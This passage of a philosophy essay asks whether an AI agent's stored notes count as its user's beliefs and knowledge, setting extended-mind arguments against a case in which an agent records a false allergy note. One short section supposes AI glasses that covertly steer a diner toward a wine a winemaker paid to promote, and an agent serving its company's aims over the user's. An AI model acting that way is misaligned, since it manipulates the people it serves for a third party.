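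The robot is one side of a dilemma. The other side is that standing beliefs affect behaviour only through conscious ones, and Gertler argues that the notebook is then not part of the explanation. Twin Otto might misread "51st" in his own handwriting as "53rd" and walk to the right street. His conscious belief would explain the walk, whatever was on the page. So a defender of the extended mind has to either give up the notebook's direct role in explaining behaviour or respond to the robot example.

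Gertler anticipates the obvious reply that only movements of Otto's own body count as his behaviour, and thinks it goes against the spirit of Clark and Chalmers's view that there is nothing sacred about skull and skin. It is also hard to find a principled rule that excludes the robot but includes an artificial arm. Requiring Otto's nervous system to contribute to the movement looks arbitrary.

A bodily rule would also count some movements that are not a person's actions. In another version of the case, the robot acts on beliefs and desires that Otto programmed into it long ago and hits him on the knee, which makes his leg shoot out. The leg is Otto's, and his own recorded beliefs and desires caused the movement, but a knee jerk is a textbook example of something a person does not do.

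The knee case is weaker than it looks, because beliefs in the head can also cause movements in the wrong way. Suppose a waiter hates his boss and realises that dropping a tray of expensive glasses would ruin the boss's party. The thought makes him so nervous that his hands shake and he drops the tray. A belief and a desire caused the accident, but he did not do it on purpose. Every theory of action has to explain how beliefs and desires must cause a movement for it to count as intentional, and a good explanation would presumably rule out the knee as well as the tray. It might not rule out the robot, which does just what Otto programmed it to do.

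A more promising reply is that beliefs and desires are not enough for action. Inga would like to see many exhibitions but goes to few, because she usually decides whether to go in light of what else is happening that day. If a robot sets off for the museum because Otto once recorded a wish to see it, Otto hasn't decided to go. The robot could therefore hold his beliefs without its movements being his actions.

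This reply separates the agent's memory from its actions, so Dana's agent might store part of her memory while the emails it sends remain its own doing. That seems acceptable, and it roughly matches how these systems work, with the notes stored in one place and the model that acts on them in another. But showing that the notes are part of Dana's memory would still leave open whether the agent's actions are hers.

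One could also accept that the robot is part of the person's mind. People already say that Dana ordered the flour when her agent placed the order. But they would say the same if a human assistant had phoned the mill, so this way of talking doesn't make the agent part of her. People who talk this way are crediting her with the result, and whether she also deserves the blame is a separate question.

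### A second mind?

A human assistant has their own beliefs and plans. If Dana's agent does too, it looks like a second mind, and A+E looks like the right description. But it is unsettled whether the agent has beliefs and plans. Smart and colleagues think it is far from clear that words such as "believe" and "know" apply to Digital Andy.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, deny more firmly that generative AI is an autonomous agent in the sense of having its own purposes. They call its behaviour "purpose-structured" but not purposeful. They give the example of a stop sign, which doesn't know that it is there to stop cars, though people placed it for that purpose. If an AI system learned from traffic data where to put new signs, it would produce sensible arrangements, but the purposes behind them would still have come from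 people.

If that is right, Dana's agent has tasks but no purposes of its own. The purposes it serves may still not be Dana's. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner who hesitates over the wine list until AI glasses whisper the name of a wine. The glasses have information about the diner's tastes and the menu, and the winemaker has paid for the promotion. The diner may be perfectly happy with the wine, but the winemaker's purpose has influenced the choice, and the glasses didn't need a mind of their own for that to happen.

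On some views, something that has a mind of its own can still be part of someone else's. Clark and Chalmers accepted that one partner's beliefs might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto, if the couple were unusually interdependent. *Why the extended mind is nothing special but is central* goes further and argues that if minds extend to artefacts when people pursue their own tasks, they extend to other people when people pursue tasks together.

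Gertler thinks such tolerance creates a problem. In Gertler's example, a demon controls Elsa's thoughts. It is always there, its messages need no decoding, and she cannot help accepting them. She once agreed to let it decide freely what she would believe, because she wanted to be rid of some unpleasant beliefs and mistook the demon for a virtuous creature. So the demon arguably meets all four criteria. Then Elsa reads Descartes and wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts. Surely the answer is yes, but if the demon is part of her mind, it isn't outside her.

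Demons are far-fetched, but Dana also gave general permission, once, to a system she believed was on her side. The story is a good reason to deny that giving such permission means endorsing every later entry. It is a weaker reason to exclude a helper that really does serve its user. If the demon only ever reminded Elsa of things she had decided for herself, it would be much less natural to call it an outside force.

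Whose purposes the agent serves therefore seems to matter more than whether it has a mind. But the user of a hosted agent may be unable to tell whose purposes it serves, and the company that controls it could have aims the user would not share.

### The person or the pair

The mental state could also belong to the person and the tool together. Clark and Chalmers described a person coupled to a tool as "a cognitive system in its own right", and also said that Otto himself is best regarded as an extended system. Harris (2019), in *Whose (Extended) Mind Is It, Anyway?*, distinguishes two claims here. One is that Otto, the man, has a belief that is partly in his notebook. The other is that the belief belongs to a larger thing made up of the man and the notebook, which Harris calls Otto+.

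Harris thinks the belief belongs to Otto+, and that Otto+ is not Otto. One argument uses the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's example of Otis, a chemistry student who copies his textbook onto cards instead of studying and reads the answers off them in the exam. It is hard to believe that Otis knows organic chemistry, even if he always has the cards with him. Harris can say that Otis+ knows it and Otis does not. Another argument is that a ship's crew use their instruments to work out together where the ship is, but this does not make the rest of the team part of any one sailor. Finally, if the notebook were literally Otto's memory, there would be little wrong with his memory, but the notebook only helps him cope with Alzheimer's disease and does not cure it.

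Clark has been less definite about the self than the 1998 paper was. *Why the Self Does Not Extend* (Harris, 2020) quotes a passage in which Clark asks whether the self leaks into the surroundings along with the mind and answers "Yes and No". He says no because conscious experience depends on the individual brain, and yes because conscious episodes are at best snapshots of a self.

Harris's view seems to imply that there are a great many thinkers. Dana has an agent, a phone and a laptop, so there might be a separate Dana+ for each. Harris replies that one hybrid could include them all. It is still odd that someone could create a new thinker by relying on an app.

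A larger difficulty is that this view leaves little of the original thesis. According to *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition*, thinking is extended when parts of the mechanism lie outside whoever has the ability. If the person and the agent have the ability as a pair, the agent is part of that pair and nothing has been extended. Harris accepts this, and says that "extended mind" is then a misnomer because no individual's mind extends.

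Treating Dana and her agent as a pair gives a natural account of the dinner. Together they had "no nut allergy" on record and acted on it, while Dana alone did neither. But people talk in the same way about a firm with a human secretary, so the account doesn't require the agent to be part of a person. It also leaves open what happened to Dana herself. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, by Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, treats the user and the AI system as a hybrid and concludes that an extender can broaden or undermine the user's agency. A pair might well become more capable while the person in it has less and less say in what the pair does.

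### Midtended cognition

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo propose a middle position between extending one person's mind and dealing with someone else's. They begin with a conversation at a conference. Someone says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring, but can't find the word to criticize his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker uses it to finish the sentence. The colleague supplied a word for an opinion the speaker already held.

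Their term for this is "midtended", from "intended" and "extended". Midtention happens when a generative system's contributions become a constitutive part of how a person intentionally makes something, and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result. They compare this to making pottery with clay that starts to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands. Theories of extended cognition assume that only the potter has ideas, while theories of social interaction assume two potters.

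They describe such cases along two dimensions. Width is the amount of context the system draws on, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written or read. Depth is the grain of the exchange:

- At the shallow end, the two sides exchange whole products, such as a finished email or picture, or complete units such as a paragraph. This is conversation, like co-authors who write a section each and then revise one another's.
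- In the middle they mix words, notes or single strokes while the work is going on, as jazz musicians do when they improvise. This is midtended cognition.
- At the deep end, the system would connect to the body or the neurons, as a brain implant might. They call this "introtension".

Persistent agents have gained much width but little depth. Dana's agent draws on months of her correspondence, but it mostly produces finished emails. When she types a menu and accepts the agent's suggestions word by word, the menu is midtended. The email that confirmed the dinner was not midtended, because she wasn't making anything at the time and had no sense of having written it. So the middle position fits an AI system that writes along with its user much better than one that works while the user is elsewhere.

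Even in writing, the sense of authorship is an uncertain guide. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo note that people may adopt a suggestion because it is what they were about to say, but also out of trust, laziness or fear that their own version would be worse. They also discuss a smart tennis racket that adjusts the player's movements during play. The player feels an uninterrupted flow and does not notice the racket at all, even though it is changing the shots. Piredda and Di Francesco would count this transparency in use as a point in the racket's favour.

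## Objections to counting tools as parts of the mind

Critics of the extended mind accept that a smart racket changes the player's shots and that an agent changes what its user knows and does, but they deny that influence, however strong, makes a tool part of someone's mind. Most of their arguments date from when the tool under discussion was a notebook, and some of them apply quite differently to an agent.

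### Coupling and constitution

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answer on Clark's behalf that it was coupled to the mathematician. Two things are coupled when changes in one drive changes in the other. Behind the joke is this argument:

1. Otto is coupled to his notebook. He always has it with him, uses it a lot and trusts it.
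2. Being coupled to something does not make a thing part of it.
3. So Otto's coupling to the notebook does not show that the notebook is part of his mind.

Adams and Aizawa call the inference from "coupled to" to "part of" the coupling–constitution fallacy. Nerve cells make a muscle contract, for example, but are not part of the muscle. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, they add that the metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms up, but the bending does not spread into the room. Calling Otto and his notebook a "cognitive system" does not help, because not every part of such a system has to think, just as not every part of a sound system, such as the volume control, makes sound.

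Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* with a joke about a neuron in V4, a visual area of the brain. Why did the neuron think there was a spiral? Because it was coupled to the monkey. Saying that the neuron thinks is just as silly as saying that a notebook does, yet the neuron really is part of the monkey's visual system. Clark's claim is that the right kind of coupling makes a thing part of a larger system that thinks, not that the thing itself thinks, and the criteria are meant to identify that kind of coupling. Clark also asks what other than coupling could settle which system a part belongs to.

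Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, denies that there is any fallacy. The critics assume they already know where the person ends, whereas extended mind theorists propose to find out by examining the couplings. So the two sides disagree about method, and the critics can't refute extended mind theorists just by pointing out that they use a different one. But defenders still need to explain why close coupling should mark the boundary of a mind when it does not mark the boundary of a muscle.

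Replacing the notebook with an agent makes Clark's question harder to answer. Only Otto uses his notebook, and Dana's customer notes are hers alone, but the model that reads those notes also serves the company's other customers. If coupling decides whose mind a part belongs to, the model would seem to belong to many minds at once. So the objection to counting the model as part of Dana's mind is stronger than before, while the objection to counting her notes is about as strong as it was.

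### Can an experiment tell the difference?

Scientists often have to separate the parts of a mechanism from things that merely affect it. Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018), in *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, describe a mechanism as an organised structure whose parts together produce some phenomenon, as the blades, handles and screw of a pair of scissors together cut a rope. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for such parts, called mutual manipulability. Something inside a mechanism is one of its working parts if it passes in both directions:

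- Change the part, and what the whole does changes.
- Change what the whole does, and the part changes.

The test needs both because one alone could wrongly count the heart as part of the mechanism of memory. Stopping someone's heart would end their remembering, but asking them to remember a word does very little to their heart.

Otto's notebook seems to pass the test. If someone changes the address in it, he walks to a different street, and if he has a reason to visit the museum, he opens the notebook. An agent passes even more easily. If someone edits Dana's customer records, her kitchen cooks different food, and if she takes on a wedding, the agent updates its own notes.

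Many philosophers think the test cannot settle the dispute. A thermostat and a room also affect each other in both directions, and so do two colleagues. The embedded view predicts the same results for Otto as the extended view does. The test excludes the room by requiring that a part already lie inside the whole, but the dispute is about whether the notebook lies inside Otto's memory. The two-way experiment in *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* has the same weakness.

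Another problem is technical: nobody can change what a whole does without changing some of its parts. If remembering the address partly consists in opening the notebook, an experimenter who makes Otto remember thereby makes him open it, and does not observe a separate effect of the whole on the part. Critics such as Michael Baumgartner call this kind of intervention "fat-handed" because it changes several things at once.

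The result also depends on how researchers describe the phenomenon. On the view that Miłkowski and colleagues set out, every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon. Otto's notebook is plainly part of the mechanism by which he gets to 53rd Street. Whether it is part of the mechanism by which he remembers depends on whether looking something up counts as remembering, and no experiment will answer that. Miłkowski and colleagues find such yes-or-no questions unproductive and would rather researchers model how brains, bodies and tools work together. Such a model would help an engineer trace how "no nut allergy" reached Dana's kitchen, but it would not settle whose mistake it was.

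### The mark of the cognitive

If coupling is not enough, one has to look at the thing itself. Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive", which is whatever distinguishes thinking from other processes. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of this, and propose two conditions of their own. One concerns content:

1. A cognitive process must involve non-derived content, which is content that does not depend on meanings that already exist.
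2. The writing in Otto's notebook has only derived content.
3. So what goes on in the notebook is not cognitive.

Words, stop signs and petrol gauges have derived content, because people agreed on what they mean. A thought about a tree does not get its content by agreement. A community can decide that a yellow flag will mean surrender, but nobody can pick out the right group of neurons and assign it a meaning.

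The best reply builds on Adams and Aizawa's concession that it is unclear how much of a cognitive process must have non-derived content. Piredda points out that Otto's brain supplies plenty of it whenever he reads his notebook. The process as a whole therefore meets the condition. The argument excludes the notebook only if what happens in it is a separate process, which defenders of the extended mind deny.

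Their other condition is that thinking consists of particular kinds of causal process, which happen to occur only in brains. In support, they argued in 2010 that brains could handle language, recognise faces in all sorts of conditions and drive cars, while DVD players, phones and personal computers could not, but machines now do all three.

The abilities of language models are a smaller problem for Adams and Aizawa than they seem, because Adams and Aizawa never thought that doing a task proves that something thinks. They discuss Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans from offices at MIT, and argue that it might have done so by a chain of simple steps, without thinking. They could say the same about a language model, but they would then need to explain which differences between a model and a brain matter, because they can no longer rely only on what the devices can't do.

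An agent's notes do not have non-derived content. "No nut allergy" is an English phrase that gets its meaning from convention, as the entries in Otto's notebook do. It is harder to tell whether the states inside the model have non-derived content. When the model reads the phrase, it turns it into long lists of numbers, which are a product of training, and nobody ever agreed on what they would mean. Engineers can inspect and alter every number, which is more than anyone can do with a brain, but they have to find out what the numbers represent rather than decide it.

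Adams and Aizawa would have difficulty arguing that the model borrowed all its meanings from the people whose writing it learned from, because of how they answered an objection from Clark. Clark had pointed out that the overlapping circles in a set diagram mean what they do by convention, yet people can think by picturing them. Adams and Aizawa replied that the convention is only part of the history of the mental image. Nobody pictured cars before someone invented them, but a mental image of a car doesn't get its meaning from the inventor. By the same reasoning, human writing might be only part of the history of a model's meanings.

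Whether the model's states have content of their own depends on which theory of content is correct, and philosophers disagree about that. Some theories require the right causal contact with the things represented, and a model trained on text has mostly had contact with words, such as "nut", rather than the things they refer to.

Even if the agent's states do have non-derived content, that would not make the agent a different mind, since neurons can carry such content and no neuron is a mind. Adams and Aizawa even allow that artificial cells in the retina might one day be part of a person's perception. But those cells would pass signals to a person who does the rest of the seeing. Dana's agent can read a message, draw a conclusion and send an answer with no contribution from her, so if this is thinking, it is hard to see what makes it hers.

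An AI agent weakens the objection that an outside tool cannot think, but this doesn't help the extended mind thesis much. Adams and Aizawa will call the agent a tool if the model's states have only derived content, which is meaning that people assign to them. If the states have non-derived content, the agent begins to look like another thinker rather than part of the user's mind.

### Rupert's case for the embedded view

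Rupert does not need a mark of the cognitive, because the argument compares two theories:

1. Whatever the extended mind thesis explains about Otto, the embedded view explains at least as well.
2. The embedded view keeps the ordinary boundary between a person and their surroundings, and the extended mind thesis gives it up.
3. Other things being equal, we should prefer the theory that makes us revise less.
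4. So we should prefer the embedded view.

Clark and Chalmers would reject the first premise. They think a notion of belief that covers both Otto and Inga is "more useful in explanation". Rupert checks this against psychologists' findings about memory, which count against treating the notebook as memory.

In one kind of experiment, people memorise the names of married couples, such as John and Sally. The experimenter then tells them that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and John's wife is now Mary. People learn the new pairs more slowly than the old ones because the old ones get in the way, which psychologists call negative transfer. Someone who writes both lists down doesn't have this problem, since they can just look at the second list.

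Another experiment, by Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower, tested memory for pairs of words such as "cow" and "ball". One group read sentences that connected the words ("The cow chased the ball"), while the other group made up their own. The second group was significantly better at completing the pairs later, a result known as the generation effect. If people could look up the pairs in an open notebook, it should make no difference who wrote the sentences because, as Rupert says, "Notepads do not generate associations".

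A defender can reply that something could lack these quirks of human memory and still be memory. If Inga learned the new couples as quickly as the old ones, nobody would say she had stopped remembering things. Piredda makes the same point about animals, whose memories may not share the limits of ours.

Rupert replies that we can define a "generic memory" that includes anything with access to stored information, but the category then explains very little. A man who lives in a library has access to every fact in it. To explain which questions he gets right, and how quickly, we need to know whether he remembers the answer or has to find the book. This seems right for psychology but is less convincing for everyday explanation, where "he thinks it's on 53rd Street" predicts Otto's walk as well as it predicts Inga's. Even there, Rupert has a point about how people talk. Otto can see his notebook,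 but it makes no sense to say "Yesterday I saw my memory of last week's trip to the beach".

*Patrolling the Mind's Boundaries* adds that real beliefs, unlike notebook entries, are integrated and change together. If Inga hears that the museum has moved, she will also change her mind about which train to take. Otto's pages stay as they are until he corrects each one.

An agent is much closer to human memory on these points. It generates associations and revises some notes in the light of others. It even confused two customers with similar names, much like the trouble people have with John's two wives, which a paper notebook could never do by itself. But Rupert considered outside stores that behave like memory, and asked why the effects should be unavoidable inside the head and optional outside it. The company could perhaps use a software update to stop its agents from confusing similar names,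 but nobody can do that for Dana. The agent also doesn't automatically receive everything Dana learns. If the customer mentions the allergy to Dana in the street, the agent has no record of it until somebody adds it.

But the agent also makes the embedded view more attractive. Saying that Dana used an outside system and it made a mistake is more natural than describing Otto as forever looking up what he needs to know, which is slightly awkward. Everyone already understands how an assistant's mistake can affect what is served at dinner. Rupert therefore loses some evidence about memory but gains a simpler explanation of the dinner.

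### Cognitive bloat

Cognitive bloat is the worry that the criteria let in far too much. Otto's telephone directory was a small example, and the web is a bigger one:

1. Anything that meets the criteria as well as Otto's notebook does is part of its user's mind.
2. For someone who always carries a phone and trusts what it finds, much of the web meets the three criteria that Clark and Chalmers call crucial.
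3. That person does not already believe everything on all those pages.
4. So the three criteria are too weak.

Requiring past endorsement would block this, but it would bring back the difficulties described earlier. Rupert discusses an alternative suggested by the philosopher William Lycan, on which the person only needs to have caused the record to exist. Rupert thinks this fails, because a person can create an enormous database with a single keystroke and have no idea what is in it. His example, from a 2004 footnote, now fairly describes how Dana got many of her customer notes.

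Piredda may have the best reply, which is that the coupling must be reliable and must also form a loop, in which something the person produces comes back and drives their thinking further. For example, a writer puts down a sentence, reads it and thinks again. A speaker's gestures can drive their thinking in the same way. Otto's notebook meets this condition because he wrote the entries he reads, but most of the web does not, since its users did not write it.

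Under the same condition, a menu that Dana and the agent revise together can count as part of Dana's mind, but the merged customer record cannot.

Agents make bloat much worse without a condition like this. A search engine returns web content only when somebody types a query, but an agent can read web pages without being asked and copy what it finds into its notes, next to things the user said. Clark and Chalmers's distinction between the Internet and a person's own files is hard to maintain when software fills the files from the Internet. Defenders could count only the entries that the user wrote or accepted, but then most of an agent's memory would not qualify, and the agent would extend its user's mind little further than a notebook does.

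### Sprevak's argument

Mark Sprevak, a philosopher, argued in 2009 that bloat is no accident of how Clark and Chalmers worded their criteria. It follows from functionalism, on which the case for Otto rests:

1. If functionalism is true, a Martian with nothing like a human brain could have beliefs, as long as its inner states did the right job.
2. To include the Martian, the description of the job has to be rough. It cannot mention the details of human memory.
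3. On such a rough description, a huge amount of material outside people's heads also does the job.
4. It is absurd to count all that material as part of people's minds.
5. So functionalism is in trouble, and the extended mind thesis cannot rely on it.

Sprevak imagines a Martian that stores its memories as ink marks inside its body. If those marks are memories, then by the parity principle the same marks in a notebook can be memories too. Clark and Chalmers would accept that conclusion. But we can also imagine a Martian that hatches with ink records of thousands of facts and has not yet consulted any of them. If a functionalist counts these records as innate beliefs, the parity principle seems to make the contents of the unread books on Otto's shelf his beliefs too. Requiring regular use and past endorsement does not exclude the books, because the Martian's records don't meet those criteria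 either.

One could define the role of memory in more detail, requiring it to show effects such as negative transfer. This would exclude the books, but it would also exclude the notebook, for Rupert's reasons. Sprevak concludes that the moderate position, which counts the notebook but not the library as part of the mind, is unstable. Defenders have to accept extension on a massive scale or give up the thesis. Since Sprevak finds massive extension implausible, the argument also counts against functionalism.

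*Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* gives functionalists a good answer. The conditions for being a psychological state at all may differ from the conditions for being a human belief. A human belief might need links to consciousness or to deliberate judgment, while Martians have their own states with their own links. Ink marks could then count as a Martian's memories without a notebook counting as a human's. Wadham, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, argues that the version of functionalism Clark relies on does not imply the extended mind thesis, and criticises Sprevak's argument along with Clark's.

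These replies may well save functionalism, but they do not support counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind. Someone who wants to count it could argue that there is no sharp line between a notebook and a library, just as Clark and Chalmers allow in-between cases for their criteria. That is reasonable for a half-read guidebook, but a library that Otto has never opened is not an in-between case, and the hatchling Martian example was meant to show that functionalists have no principled way to exclude it.

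An agent makes Sprevak's problem worse. A notebook only stores information, whereas an agent also searches, compares, plans and writes. If reasoning is described roughly enough, all of this could count as Dana's own reasoning, including whatever the agent works out while she is asleep.

It also raises the question of whose belief this is, which never came up for Otto because nobody thought the belief might be the notebook's. A functionalist who accepts that Martians could have beliefs can hardly deny that an agent could, just because it runs on a computer. The line "no nut allergy" guided what the agent did, although Dana had never read it. If the line is a belief at all, a functionalist has at least as much reason to call it the agent's as Dana's.

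## Does a person believe what the agent has stored?

Even if a functionalist may call the lines in an agent's memory the agent's own beliefs, some of them could be its user's beliefs as well. Much depends on how each line got there. Here are four entries from the memory of Dana's agent:

1. "The boathouse kitchen has no oven." Dana dictated this after visiting the boathouse.
2. "Dana prefers afternoon deliveries." The agent inferred this from a month of orders. She chose afternoons that month only because her van was at the garage in the mornings.
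3. "The wholesale market closes on the first Monday of the month." The agent copied this from the market's website.
4. "No nut allergy." This is the line from the merged record, which Dana never read.

### What each entry predicts

Clark and Chalmers count information as a belief if it guides a person as beliefs do, so one can test whether an entry is a belief by checking how well it predicts what Dana will do and say. Smart thinks this is why automatic endorsement matters. If Otto sometimes doubted his notebook and walked to 52nd Street instead of the address in it, nobody could predict his route by reading it. He doesn't have to accept every entry, though, because if he always ignores the ones he has crossed out, the rest still predict what he will do.

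The oven entry suits the extended mind thesis best. Dana accepted the fact, had the agent store it and relies on the file, so on that thesis she believes the boathouse has no oven, even if she has since forgotten her visit. On the embedded view, she believes only that her notes cover the boathouse, and she will learn that it has no oven when she looks. On both views, she will plan a cold menu at her desk. But suppose a client stops her in the street and asks for a hot dinner at the boathouse. Someone who believed it had no oven would say so. Dana will probably say she has to check, which fits the embedded view better.

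Wikforss (2014), in *Extended Belief and Extended Knowledge*, thinks this need to find out separates Otto from Inga. Clark and Chalmers dismissed the extra step in explaining what Otto does as unnecessary, since nobody adds one for Inga. Wikforss answers that when Inga remembers, a belief she already has becomes conscious, whereas Otto performs a further action, opening a notebook, which has to be explained by his wanting to find out where the museum is. Chalmers conceded in 2008 that when explaining why Otto reaches for the notebook, "we speak naturally as if Otto lacked the extended belief".

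The extended mind thesis covers desires as well as beliefs, so it could apply to the delivery entry, which is about a preference. But the entry does not function as one of Dana's desires. The agent uses it to make bookings, and if she reads it, she will say that she likes mornings. It therefore fails automatic endorsement, and on the embedded view it is just a wrong guess about her. Even a correct guess would only have described a preference she already had. Daniel Weiskopf, in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*, finds it hard to imagine a desire stored outside the head, partly because wanting something usually involves a felt urge.

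Under the extended mind thesis, whether Dana believes the market entry depends on whether belief requires past endorsement. If it does, she does not believe the entry, because she never accepted it. If it doesn't, she believes it as long as she normally consults the agent about her shopping and accepts its answers. On the embedded view, she does not believe it yet but would if she looked. Wikforss calls this a disposition to believe and warns against confusing it with a standing belief. In an example from the philosopher Katalin Farkas, Lotte downloads a 37-volume history from a source she trusts completely. She can look up any battle in seconds, but hardly anyone would call her a historian. Similarly, Dana may drive to the market on the first Monday of the month without asking the agent, and find it shut. The embedded view explains the wasted trip, while the extended mind thesis without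 past endorsement implies that she believed all along that the market was closed.

The allergy line also divides extended mind theorists. Those who require past endorsement will say Dana never believed it, while those who don't may say that before the dinner she believed the customer could eat nuts. The second group has some evidence, because if a waiter had asked her, she would have consulted the agent and told him there was no allergy. But suppose the customer had rung and said, "You do remember my allergy?" A person who believed there was no allergy would have been surprised, while Dana would have gone to look. The embedded view predicts how she would respond to both the waiter and the customer.

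### Looking up one's own beliefs

Inga can usually say what she believes without consulting anything, and more reliably than anyone watching her could. Philosophers call this privileged access. Otto has to open his notebook, and anyone standing next to him can read the same page. Gertler imagines that Otto has a twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. The two share one notebook, and each trusts every entry, whichever of them wrote it. If the notebook holds Otto's beliefs, it also holds Ingo's, and each twin learns his brother's beliefs the same way he learns his own. Similarly, if what the agent has stored about Dana's customers counts as her beliefs, any employee with the password could find out those beliefs as easily as she could.

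Schwengerer, in *Extending Introspection*, defends extended belief against this objection. Otto can follow the rule "If something is written in your notebook, believe that you believe it." The rule cannot mislead him, because he automatically endorses what he reads. Endorsing it means believing it, so he has the belief by the time he reports it. An onlooker can follow a similar rule about Otto's notebook, but is not guaranteed access to it and cannot tell from the page whether Otto is thinking about the museum at that moment. Schwengerer applies the same reasoning to notes in the cloud and concludes that looking up one's beliefs is a separate kind of self-knowledge, somewhere between introspection and working out what someone else thinks.

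But if reading an entry is enough to make Dana believe it, her report will be true whether or not she believed it the day before. The rule would work just as well for a railway timetable she trusts. So Schwengerer has shown that Dana can find out what she believes now, which someone who holds the embedded view would also accept, but not that the file held her beliefs before she opened it.

Schwengerer also points out that notes on a phone have no handwriting to show who wrote them. When Dana reads "The boathouse kitchen has no oven" and "No nut allergy", she can't see which of them she dictated, and she may not remember. If past endorsement makes an entry her belief, she can't always tell by looking which entries are her beliefs.

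### Contradictions and overnight changes

Suppose Dana remembers that the allergic customer once sent back a dessert because it contained nuts. Her memory now conflicts with her file. Weiskopf describes a man in the same position, Waldo, who has a patchy memory and writes down that the museum is on 53rd Street. Later he hears, and remembers, that the city has torn it down, but his page, like Otto's, doesn't change. If the page is one of his beliefs, he believes both that the museum is there and that it is gone, and it is unclear what anyone could predict from that.

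People sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, but Wikforss argues that psychologists can explain those cases. In Capgras delusion, for example, brain damage removes the feeling that normally comes with seeing a close relative, and the patient concludes that the relative is an impostor. Nothing of this kind has happened to Waldo. He is irrational only if we already count his notebook as part of his mind.

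Agents solve only half of this problem, since they can revise a note to fit their other notes but not to fit what Dana remembers. Weiskopf requires only that outside notes change when relevant news arrives, even if the method differs from the brain's. A person could reread a whole notebook after each new entry, but almost nobody does, and a larger notebook will probably contain more contradictions. In Weiskopf's example of a device that would qualify, a woman called Wanda has an electronic memory that is connected directly to her brain and changes along with her other beliefs.

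If Dana notices the disagreement, she will probably ring the customer, as she would if two waiters had told her different things. People treat sources this way, and sometimes their own memories too, but Dana doesn't need to be told that she remembers the dessert before she can weigh that memory against the file.

The extended mind thesis has more trouble when the agent rewrites an entry. Suppose the agent tidies its memory overnight, confuses the boathouse with another venue, and changes the entry to "The boathouse kitchen has an oven." If the thesis doesn't require past endorsement, it seems to imply that Dana went to bed with a true belief and woke up with a false one, although she hadn't seen, heard or worked out anything in between. If it does require past endorsement, she woke up with no belief about the oven, because the agent had deleted the line she endorsed and she had never accepted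 the new one.

The criteria also leave it unclear when a rewritten entry would become one of her beliefs. Gertler imagines that someone secretly replaces Otto's notebook for about an hour with a copy that lists the museum's address as 51st Street. An hour is too short for the copy to count as a constant in his life, so its contents are not yet his standing beliefs. If he opens it to find out what he has believed all along, he gets the wrong answer and cannot tell. Dana would have the same problem the morning after the agent's tidying, and Clark and Chalmers don't say how many days it would last.

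A defender could reply that people's own memories also change without their noticing. In *The Write Kind of Memory*, Popple (2026) argues against Otto's notebook on the grounds that human memory reconstructs the past and does not simply store it. An agent that rewrites its notes is more like a brain in this respect than the notebook is. So a change without new experience does not by itself show that the entry was never Dana's belief.

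But if Dana had a false memory of the boathouse, one of her other memories of the place, such as serving cold salmon there, might make her doubt it. Those memories can't make her doubt the rewritten line until she reads it. It is simpler to say that the agent's notes changed overnight and that Dana's beliefs may change when she reads them at breakfast.

### Knowledge and credit

Knowledge requires more than belief. The belief must also be true, and it can't be a lucky guess. Nobody could have known "No nut allergy", because it was false. The interesting cases are those in which the agent's entry is right.

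Wheeler's *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right* discusses a 2011 experiment by Sparrow and colleagues in which participants typed 40 pieces of trivia into a computer. Those who expected the computer to delete the statements remembered more of them than those who expected it to save them. Telling participants to remember the statements made no significant difference. In a further study, people tended to remember where a fact was stored when they did not remember the fact itself. Wheeler argues that, before they look it up, such people know the fact if the computer is part of their mind, but know only how to find it if the embedded view is right. On this account, one has to settle whether the computer is part of a person's mind before settling what the person knows.

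The epistemologist Duncan Pritchard, whose view Wikforss discusses, offers a stricter test. Knowledge has to come from an ability that is integrated into the person's "cognitive character", roughly their settled ways of finding out what is true. Otto passes because he chose to rely on a notebook, keeps it in order and takes responsibility for it. A man whose device fed him true information would fail if he had no idea where the information came from and never checked it. Dana does well on this test for facts about the oven. To do as well for the market's closing days, she would need some idea of where the agent gets such facts and how often it is right, but so far she has seldom checked.

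Wikforss doubts that responsibility matters this much. People know what they see without choosing to trust their eyes. And Lotte could be extremely responsible, interviewing experts to find the best history and always keeping it with her, without becoming an expert herself. This second objection is strong against the claim that she knows all 37 volumes before she opens them, but it does not count against Pritchard's test as applied to what she has read.

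According to a review of the collection *Extended Epistemology*, Carter and Kallestrup raise a puzzle about how Otto could check his notebook. He can't use the notebook to show that it is reliable, and he can't use his memory, because it is failing. Dana is in a better position because she could ring ten customers and compare their answers with the file.

Smart shows how a check of this kind can earn a person credit. He imagines a gallery visitor, Gustav, whose headset runs a real app that identifies paintings. When Smart tested the app on Klimt's *The Kiss*, it named a different painting with the same title, by Francesco Hayez. But the app also displays a picture of its proposed match, so Gustav can compare the two paintings and reject a wrong answer. When he identifies a painting correctly, it is partly because he made that comparison. Dana would earn credit in the same way if she compared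 a note with the customer's original message.

Credit matters here because some philosophers, including John Greco, treat it as part of knowledge. When we say that people know something, Greco writes, "we credit them for getting it right". Wheeler tests this idea with Seneca's story of Calvisius Sabinus, a rich Roman who could not remember even the names of Homer's heroes. Sabinus bought slaves, had each memorise poetry, and kept them at the end of his couch at dinner so he could ask them for lines to repeat. Most people would credit the slaves with knowing the poems, although Sabinus had planned and paid for the arrangement.

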